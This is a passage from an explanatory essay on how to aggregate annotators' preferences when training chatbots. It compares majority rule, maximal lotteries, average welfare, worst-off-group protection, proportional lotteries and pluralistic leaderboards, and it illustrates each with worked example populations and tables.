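Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) looks for a mix of responses that no other available mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. It also uses only counts of how often people prefer one response to another, but no method can do better when each person makes one comparison.

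The gap between the two methods widens when developers keep the trained chatbot close to the original one, as they usually do. RLHF's worst-case distortion can then grow exponentially with β, while NLHF's stays the same. This happens when annotators mostly see comparisons with a popular response that the original chatbot almost never writes. The scores fit those comparisons well but fit other pairs less well. Because the trained chatbot has to stay close to the original, it can't write the popular response often and has to choose among responses whose scores are less accurate.

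This result relies on a large difference between the responses that annotators compare and those the chatbot tends to write. Developers often sample the compared responses from the chatbot itself, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be in that case. Their bounds also describe worst cases, so they don't show how much utility existing chatbots lose. Any comparison of averages assumes that a utility of 1 means the same for everyone, which preference data can't confirm.

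### Asking the same person again

Repeated questions can recover some of the lost information. Suppose people in the last example compare the valuable response with one of the others three times, without remembering their answers. The valuable response wins all three comparisons for 23% of people and loses all three for 19%. The strong preferences of the minority show up as consistency, while the majority's weak preferences make it waver. (Two repeats would still give a tie, because the shares who pick each response both times would be equal.)

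Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many times each person must be able to repeat a comparison on the same task in order to rank AI models by average utility. This number grows only with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap between two models' averages, so halving the gap adds a fixed number of repeats. Aiyer and Shao also prove that no method can do better than logarithmic growth.

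The reason is that one answer per person reveals only the average chance p that the first model wins. Several answers also reveal the averages of p², p³ and so on, up to the number of repeats. The difference in a person's utilities is a more complicated function of her own p:

u(A) − u(B) = (1/β) × log(p / (1 − p)) = (1/β) × [(p − (1 − p)) + (p² − (1 − p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1 − p)³)/3 + …]

Each extra repeat adds another term, and the error from stopping early shrinks exponentially. The obvious alternative is to estimate each person's utilities separately, keep the estimates within the possible range, and average them. That method can need a number of repeats that grows with 1/Δ², because limiting the estimates to that range biases them towards the middle.

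One of Aiyer and Shao's methods chooses at random how many answers to use from each person and gives extra weight to the later terms when it reaches them. In their simulations, it used between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per person and task on average, although a few people had to answer more often. It still needs many people, and that number grows with 1/Δ². Chatbot Arena's data from January 2024 contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three per user. Those votes were not repeats of the same comparison.

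Inferring how strongly people prefer a response from how consistently they choose it depends on people contradicting themselves less when they care more. If someone always picks the response she likes slightly better, her answers look the same as those of someone with a strong preference. The earlier study that repeated questions after three days was too small to show whether people are more consistent when they care more. Weak preferences would also look strong if people remembered their earlier answers and repeated them.

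Shirali and colleagues propose an alternative to repeating the same question. Their correction to direct preference optimisation requires only a second comparison by the same annotator, and it reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

### Would whole rankings help?

A developer with complete rankings could fit one Plackett-Luce model to them instead of splitting them into pairs. The scores then depend on more than the pair counts, so they can differ between populations 1 and 2. But they still don't match people's favourites. The table compares the actual shares of first choices with the shares that each fitted model predicts:

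| Source | F, S and N in population 1 | F, S and N in population 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual first choices | 40%, 35%, 25% | 5%, 35%, 60% |
| One score per reply, fitted to pairs | 24.5%, 30.1%, 45.4% | 24.5%, 30.1%, 45.4% |
| One score per reply, fitted to whole rankings | 20%, 30%, 50% | 29.8%, 28.6%, 41.6% |

Using whole rankings makes the prediction for population 1 worse and reverses the difference between the populations. N is the favourite of far more people in population 2, but its predicted share is 41.6% there, compared with 50% in population 1. The fitted model also puts F slightly above S in population 2, although 60 people prefer S to F and only five like F best.

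This happens because the Plackett-Luce model treats last place as strong evidence of a low score. A response that comes last was not drawn at any stage, even when only one other response was left. Nobody ranks N last in population 1, but 35 people do in population 2. The model can't represent N as loved by many people and disliked by many others, so it gives N a score in between.

The same thing happens with the response that 19% of people value highly. If everyone ranked it with three of the others, it would come first in 32% of rankings and last in 31%, while each of the others would come first in only 23%, so the rankings would show that it is unusual. But a single Plackett-Luce model fitted to those rankings would score it below the other three, whereas pairs left it tied with them. Fitting the model to favourites alone would put it first, but doing the same in population 1 would predict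 that only 38% of people prefer N to F, when 60% do.

Gölz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about average utility. Almost all their results still hold when people judge several responses at once. With two or more comparisons per person, a complex enough method might beat the lower limit D by using the links between each person's answers. But the limit still applies to any method that never chooses a response that would lose a majority vote against every other response, a precaution most people would consider reasonable.

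More data of any kind can only make the estimates of the model's scores more precise. The model has fewer free parameters than the profile, so some very different populations must end up with the same scores. A mixture model can keep more of the information if its groups are identifiable, but the developer then has to decide how to combine the groups.

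## What should aggregation preserve?

Whether a developer combines the preferences of individuals or groups, a single policy for the chatbot can't preserve everything we might want. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when people rank three or more responses, the only rule for combining their rankings that meets a few desirable conditions is a dictatorship, in which the group ranking follows one particular person whatever the others think. Conitzer and colleagues list the conditions. The rule must work for any rankings people hold and always produce a complete, transitive group ranking. If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking must put A above B. The group's order of A and B may depend only on how people order those two, which is again the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

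Independence is usually the condition that aggregation rules violate. In population 1, 40 people rank the replies F, N, S, another 35 rank them S, N, F, and 25 rank them N, S, F. Counting first choices puts F ahead of N by 40 to 25. If the company drops S from the candidate set, N beats F by 60 to 40, even though everyone still ranks F and N in the same order.

Arrow's theorem covers only rules that start from rankings and end with one ranking. A developer can avoid it by collecting data on how strongly people prefer each response, or by producing a set of responses or a probability for each one instead of a single ranking. But she still has to decide what to give up, and more data can't settle that decision because it is partly moral.

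Conitzer and colleagues want developers to make this decision openly instead of leaving it to standard training. They suggest having a jury rank each candidate set, then combining the rankings with a rule the developer chose and can defend, before training any reward model. They expect the result to be fairer, miss fewer considerations and win wider acceptance. They don't say which rule to choose.

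### The majority's will

The case for majority rule is that it gives each person one vote and doesn't require anyone to compare how strongly different people feel. If the company always offers F when 60 of 100 people prefer N, it sides with the smaller group for no stated reason.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, propose a version of majority rule that also works when majorities form a cycle. A maximal lottery gives each response a probability, chosen so that no other response or lottery would beat it on average. Write p(A) for the probability of response A, and the margin of A over B for the number of people who prefer A minus the number who prefer B. Then for every response B,

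sum over all A of p(A) × margin(A over B) ≥ 0

In population 1, N beats F by 20 votes and S by 30, so N gets a probability of 100%. In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the *other two*. We can apply this to the marriage partners in May's experiment, where X beat Y by 16 votes, Y beat Z by 52, and Z beat X by 4:

| Partner | Margin between the other two | Probability |
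| --- | --- | --- |
| X | 52 | 72% |
| Y | 4 | 6% |
| Z | 16 | 22% |

We can check this by comparing the lottery with Z. The lottery loses by 4 votes when it picks X and wins by 52 when it picks Y, and these cancel out on average (with unrounded probabilities, 52/72 × 4 and 4/72 × 52 are both about 2.9).

Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning from human feedback approximates a maximal lottery, so developers already have a way to train for one. They also cite a theorem that maximal lotteries are the only rule of their kind to satisfy probabilistic versions of Arrow's main conditions. Computing a maximal lottery requires only a count, for each pair of responses, of how many annotators prefer each one.

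The main objection to maximal lotteries is that 51% of people can determine the outcome entirely. Kim and colleagues point out that if support for one of two responses rises from just under half to just over half, its probability jumps from 0 to 1. They also list a failure of monotonicity, a stranger defect in which gaining support can lower a response's probability. If five of May's students had switched from Y to X, X's margin over Y would have risen from 16 to 26, but X's probability would have fallen from 72% to 63% because the larger margin raises Z's probability.

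### Average welfare

A majority's mild preference can outvote a minority's strong one, whereas an average takes strength into account. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticizes averaging but sets out the best-known argument for it, which comes from John Harsanyi. Suppose each person's preferences between risky outcomes, and the AI's, are consistent enough for a utility function to represent them. Suppose also that everyone agrees on how likely each outcome is, and that the AI prefers whatever everybody prefers. Harsanyi proved in 1955 that the AI's utility function must then be a weighted sum of everyone's. He argued for equal weights, because someone who didn't know which person she would turn out to be should consider each equally likely.

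Rankings don't contain enough information to apply this to population 1. Let everyone's favourite be worth 1, their last choice 0, and their second choice m. The average values are

- F: 0.40
- S: 0.35 + 0.25m
- N: 0.25 + 0.75m

All three averages equal 0.40 when m, the value of a second choice, is 0.2. F has the highest average if m is lower, and N does if m is higher. To tell which is the case, the company would need ratings, or repeated choices that show how firmly people hold their preferences.

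Ratings are hard to compare between people, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* adds that annotators are usually judging whether a reply is helpful or harmless by a standard they were given, rather than reporting their own welfare. Adding up those judgements therefore doesn't measure anyone's wellbeing.

An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) addresses this by maximising average welfare subject to limits on the harm to any individual or group, though someone still has to set those limits. It shows how to turn them into a training procedure when people's utilities are weighted sums of known features, and illustrates the results with preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems.

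### The position of the worst-off group

Some people think the group that does worst should have priority, not just a guaranteed minimum. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argues that where egalitarian norms of justice apply to an AI system, they require particular attention to its effects on the worst-off members of society.

Chidambaram and colleagues give a method for groups that a mixture model has recovered. Their EM-DPO algorithm trains one copy of the chatbot for each group. A group's regret is how much less reward it expects from a shared chatbot than from its own copy. The aim is to make the largest regret as small as possible:

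1. Give every group the same weight.
2. Train the shared chatbot on everyone's choices, counting an annotator's choices for more if she probably belongs to a heavily weighted group.
3. Measure each group's regret, and raise the weights of the groups with the most.
4. Repeat from step 2.

They tested it on the simulated people from their earlier experiments. The table shows the largest regret of any recovered group:

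| Method | Survey answers from four countries | Invented personalities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Min-max regret | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| One chatbot trained on everyone | 3.18 | 4.14 |
| Equal mixture of the copies | 3.54 | 6.26 |

Compared with ordinary training, the largest regret fell by 46% in the first test and by 17% in the second. But these regrets are for the groups that EM-DPO found, and in the second test those groups didn't match the three real ones. A real group that was split across several of them could be doing worse than the table shows.

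In population 1, we can treat the people with each ranking as a group and use the same values of 1, m and 0. If everyone gets N, the largest regret is 1 − m, for the people who wanted F or S. If the chatbot gives each reply a third of the time, every group has a regret of (2 − m)/3. The equal lottery is therefore best when m is below 0.5, and N when it is above. When m is between 0.2 and 0.5, average welfare favours N instead.

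That calculation does not use the sizes of the groups (40, 35 and 25), which is the main objection to the method. If the algorithm treated one eccentric person as a group, it would protect her as much as the other 99 people combined. The developer therefore has to decide how large or how vulnerable a group must be to count.

### Each group's proportional share

Proportionality makes a group's size matter without letting the largest group win every time. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk based on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness, argues that fairness requires respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength, and defends the use of randomness for this purpose. (Strength of claim isn't the same as number of supporters, but the two coincide if everybody's claim is equally strong.)

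The simplest proportional rule, which social choice theorists call random dictatorship, picks a person at random and uses her favourite. In population 1, this gives F 40% of the time, S 35% and N 25%. The rule requires knowing everyone's favourite, which anonymous pairwise comparisons don't reveal.

Kim and colleagues get as close as they can with pairs. A response can't have more first places than it has supporters in its weakest comparison, as we saw earlier, so they make each response's probability proportional to that limit. In population 1, the limits are 40 for F, 35 for S and 60 for N, which add up to 135:

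| Reply | Limit | Probability | First places in population 1 | First places in population 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F | 40 | 29.6% | 40 | 5 |
| S | 35 | 25.9% | 35 | 35 |
| N | 60 | 44.4% | 25 | 60 |

The method can't distinguish the two populations, but it guarantees every response at least 100/135, or 74%, of its share of first places, whichever population is real. The guarantee weakens as the number of responses grows. Kim and colleagues prove that with M responses, no method based on pair counts can always guarantee a group more than 2/M of its share, which is half for four responses and a fifth for ten.

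The method is also hard to exploit. If the 40 people who want F all pretended to like N least, F's probability would rise only from 29.6% to 32%.

Proportionality can't be combined with a rule that always picks the Condorcet winner. In population 1, such a rule picks N every time, so the 75 people who want F or S never get their choice. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that shifts gradually between the two aims. They tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. At the proportional end, every film got at least 49% of its share of first places, and the recommended film beat a randomly chosen one 60% of the time. At the other end, the win rate was 78%, but some films with supporters were never recommended. With a small language model and invented preferences among ten colours, even the proportional version gave the worst-represented colour only 9% of its share.

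A company can also serve several groups by offering a list. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, apply this idea to chatbot rankings. Suppose 60% of users rank six chatbots a, b, c, d, e, f and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. A Bradley-Terry leaderboard ranks a, b and c as the top three, so 40% of users would try the three chatbots they like least. Haghtalab and colleagues construct a second population with the same pair counts in which everybody's favourite is a, b or c, so the same top three would suit everyone.

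They require local stability, meaning that no chatbot outside the top k is preferred to *all* of the top k by more than 1/k of users. In the first population, 40% of users prefer f to all of the top three, a, b and c. This is more than a third, so the leaderboard fails the requirement. Checking this requires several comparisons from the same person, because we need to know whether the users who prefer f to a also prefer it to b and c.

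The algorithm builds the list in rounds. It chooses a few chatbots that represent many users well, sets those users aside, and chooses a smaller batch for the users who remain. The number of comparisons each user must make is roughly proportional to k. The proven guarantee is weak. It allows about 16 times as many dissatisfied users as the requirement does, so it guarantees nothing for lists of 16 or fewer. The method did much better in simulations based on data from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), with 20 chatbots and users grouped by the kind of prompt they write. Its rankings never broke the requirement, while the Bradley-Terry ranking broke it at the top four or five places when users within a group had similar tastes.

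Local stability is also easy to meet when the list is short. In population 1, any two of the three replies pass, because the excluded reply would need more than 50 first places for the pair to fail. Single transferable vote is stricter because it guarantees places for both F and S.

### The distribution of opinion itself

A researcher may want aggregation to represent accurately what people think, and decide later what to do about it. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a set of reward models, each with a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that prefer one response equals the share of people who prefer it. If 60% of people prefer response N to response F, the models that score N higher should have 60% of the total weight.

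For population 1, three models with the rankings F > N > S (weight 40%), S > N > F (35%) and N > S > F (25%) would be perfectly calibrated. Four models with the rankings and weights of population 2 would also be perfectly calibrated for population 1. The method therefore preserves the division of opinion on each pair, but not necessarily the camps that produced it. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues accept this and aim for any calibrated set.

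Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally very hard, but a small set can provably be nearly calibrated. If we draw k people at random and give each a reward model, the average squared error in the share preferring one response in a pair to the other is at most 1/(4k). So 25 models are typically off by no more than about ten percentage points, however large the population. In practice, the sets were built one model at a time, with each model trained on the errors that the previous ones left, and they were better calibrated than the best possible single reward model.

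One worry is that a faithful picture of a population includes views that nearly everyone finds repugnant. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues prove that a developer can remove outlier models without losing much calibration, where an outlier disagrees with the population at least twice as often as the best single model does, plus an allowance for calibration error. In population 1, the ranking that fits people best, N, S, F, still disagrees with them on 38% of pairs, so a model would have to disagree on more than 77% to count as an outlier. Even the opposite ranking disagrees on only 62%, so no model counts as an outlier in a population this divided. Where there are outliers, the criterion is how unusual their views are, not how harmful.

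### A record that people were undecided

None of these methods records how many people couldn't choose. A tie usually counts as half a vote for each side. If 10 people prefer F to S and 90 are undecided, F gets 55% of the vote, just as it would if 55 people firmly preferred F and 45 firmly preferred S. A maximal lottery would always select F in both cases.

The argument for separating the two kinds of undecided answer is that they call for different behaviour. The company can choose the cheaper or safer reply if people are indifferent, but if they are torn, picking one for them hides a difficult choice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests that a good assistant should then help the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is better.

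But the chatbot still has to give a response, and annotators may abstain to avoid the effort of deciding. A simple compromise would be to record how many annotators preferred the first response in each pair, how many preferred the second, and how many were undecided, and to let undecided annotators mark whether they were indifferent or torn. Any of the rules above could still use the first two counts. The third would show where a narrow majority comes from only a handful of people.

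### Must one response serve everyone?

Most of the conflict between these aims disappears if different users can get different replies. Conitzer and colleagues compare the problem to a group choosing a restaurant, where people who disagree strongly can split up and eat at different places. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues describe three ways to use a set of chatbots: show the user several replies or merge them into one, pick the chatbot that suits the user, or draw one at random according to the chatbots' weights.

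The last two are easy to confuse, because both give a varied set of replies across the population. For the individual user they are very different. Here is what the members of population 1 would receive:

| What the chatbot does | Users who get their favourite | Users who get their least favourite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always gives N | 25% | 0% |
| Always gives F | 40% | 60% |
| Draws a reply in proportion to first choices | 34.5% | 38% |
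| Matches the reply to the user | 100% | 0% |

A random draw represents the population fairly, but it gives a devout widow the secular reply 35% of the time. Proportional lotteries make more sense for tasks such as suggesting story ideas, where variety is valuable in itself, than for consoling someone.

Matching has drawbacks too. It may reinforce what people already believe, which is one reason Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues prefer a small set of models to one for every user. Conitzer and colleagues add that some institutions, such as a national government, may need one system for everybody, and that several AI systems with different goals could conflict. Matching also works only if the company knows what the user wants. In PRISM-X, the personalised chatbot was only slightly more popular than the pooled one.

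What aggregation should preserve depends heavily on whom the reply affects. A condolence message mainly affects its reader, so there is little reason to impose the majority's taste on her. Advice about how to treat an employee or a child also affects people who aren't in the conversation, and giving each user the answer she prefers would ignore their interests.

### Does every stable preference deserve weight?

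An annotator's preference may stay firm under repeated questioning but rest on prejudice or a false belief. Those who would still count it worry about who decides which preferences to correct. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether the "true" values that a correction is meant to uncover exist, and whether developers could abuse such corrections to remove inconvenient feedback.

Critics of preference aggregation argue that counting every preference equally isn't neutral. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, if most annotators don't notice antisemitic tropes or sexually demeaning images, a system trained on their judgements will almost certainly cause harm. The paper suggests giving more weight to the people a reply could hurt, who also tend to know more about the harm. In some cases they might have a veto. For instance, most users might enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted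 stories, but copyright holders could reasonably refuse to allow this.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a more basic criticism, that preference data don't distinguish preferences based on considered values from those caused by addiction, social pressure or a passing fad. Economists and philosophers have proposed "laundering" preferences by working out what people would want if they were fully informed and unbiased, but deciding what counts as full information already requires a view about what matters. Preferences also leave out reasons. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, their moral disagreement looks like a difference in taste.

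The same concern leads some philosophers to doubt that aggregation can settle moral questions. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, argue that where people reasonably disagree, crowdsourcing, RLHF and training on written principles all fail to give a chatbot's answers enough justification or political legitimacy. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, also argue that common targets such as "helpful, honest and harmless" lack the right kind of justification.

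These criticisms are reasons not to treat preferences as final, but an aggregation rule is still needed because people may disagree even after hearing each other's reasons. Conitzer and colleagues also consider input that goes beyond bare preferences. In one of their proposals, annotators explain their rankings by saying how well each response satisfies principles from a fixed list, and the system learns separately how to judge by each principle and how to combine the judgements.

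False beliefs are easier to handle than prejudice, because the developer can correct them and ask annotators again without trying to change their values. With prejudice, it helps to separate what the dataset records from what the chatbot is allowed to say. A dataset can show, for example, that 20% of annotators prefer a demeaning reply, while a limit on harm prevents the chatbot from giving it. Removing those annotators from the dataset would hide the prejudice and prevent anyone else from checking whether the developer had a good reason to remove them.

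### Does a bland compromise respect pluralism?

In population 1, the neutral reply wins under both majority rule and the Borda count, which standard training approximates. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the Borda count favours broad acceptability over strong support. They also report the classic complaint that this rewards bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

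There is a good case for N because nobody in population 1 ranks it last and it doesn't presume anything about a stranger's religion. Societies with many faiths often rely on such neutral language in public. Similarly, a moment of silence can be acceptable to people who would never agree on a prayer.

But if every chatbot gave N to every grieving user, no one would get the religious or secular comfort that most of population 1 wanted, and the replies would lose the range of values present in the annotations. A compromise that seems reasonable in one reply may seem to erase those values when a chatbot repeats it millions of times.

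To decide, it would help to know how good the second-best reply, N, is. People who rate N at 80 and their favourite at 90 have found common ground, whereas people who rate it at 15 have only avoided something worse. The rankings would be the same in both cases. It also matters what happens after the reply. N asks the user what would help, so she can steer the conversation towards faith or away from it with one more message. A neutral reply that only offered condolences would be much harder to defend. Presenting a religious and a secular condolence side by side would technically represent more people, but it would be an odd thing to send to someone in mourning.

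### Matching the data to the aim

Each aim needs different information, so a developer should choose the aim before choosing the annotation format. The table gives the least demanding data that would support each one, assuming enough annotators:

| Aim | Least data needed | Remaining difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the majority | One pair per person | A 51% majority can win everything |
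| Match the split of opinion on each pair | One pair per person | Different camps can produce the same splits |
| Give each favourite roughly its share | One pair per person | The guarantee weakens as responses are added |
| Give each favourite exactly its share | Each person's favourite, from a full ranking or several linked pairs | Lower preferences don't count |
| Choose a representative set | Several pairs per person | Short lists can still leave out large groups |
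| Preserve the share of people with each ranking | Full rankings, or several pairs per person if people are transitive | Long rankings need too many people |
| Count only lasting preferences | Repeats | People may remember their answers |
| Record indecision | Abstentions | Indifference and conflict look alike unless annotators say which it was |
| Maximise average welfare | Intensities, or repeats if people waver more when they care less | Strength may not be comparable between people |
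| Protect the worst-off group | Several pairs per person or full rankings to find the groups, plus intensities or repeats to compare their losses | Someone has to decide which groups count |
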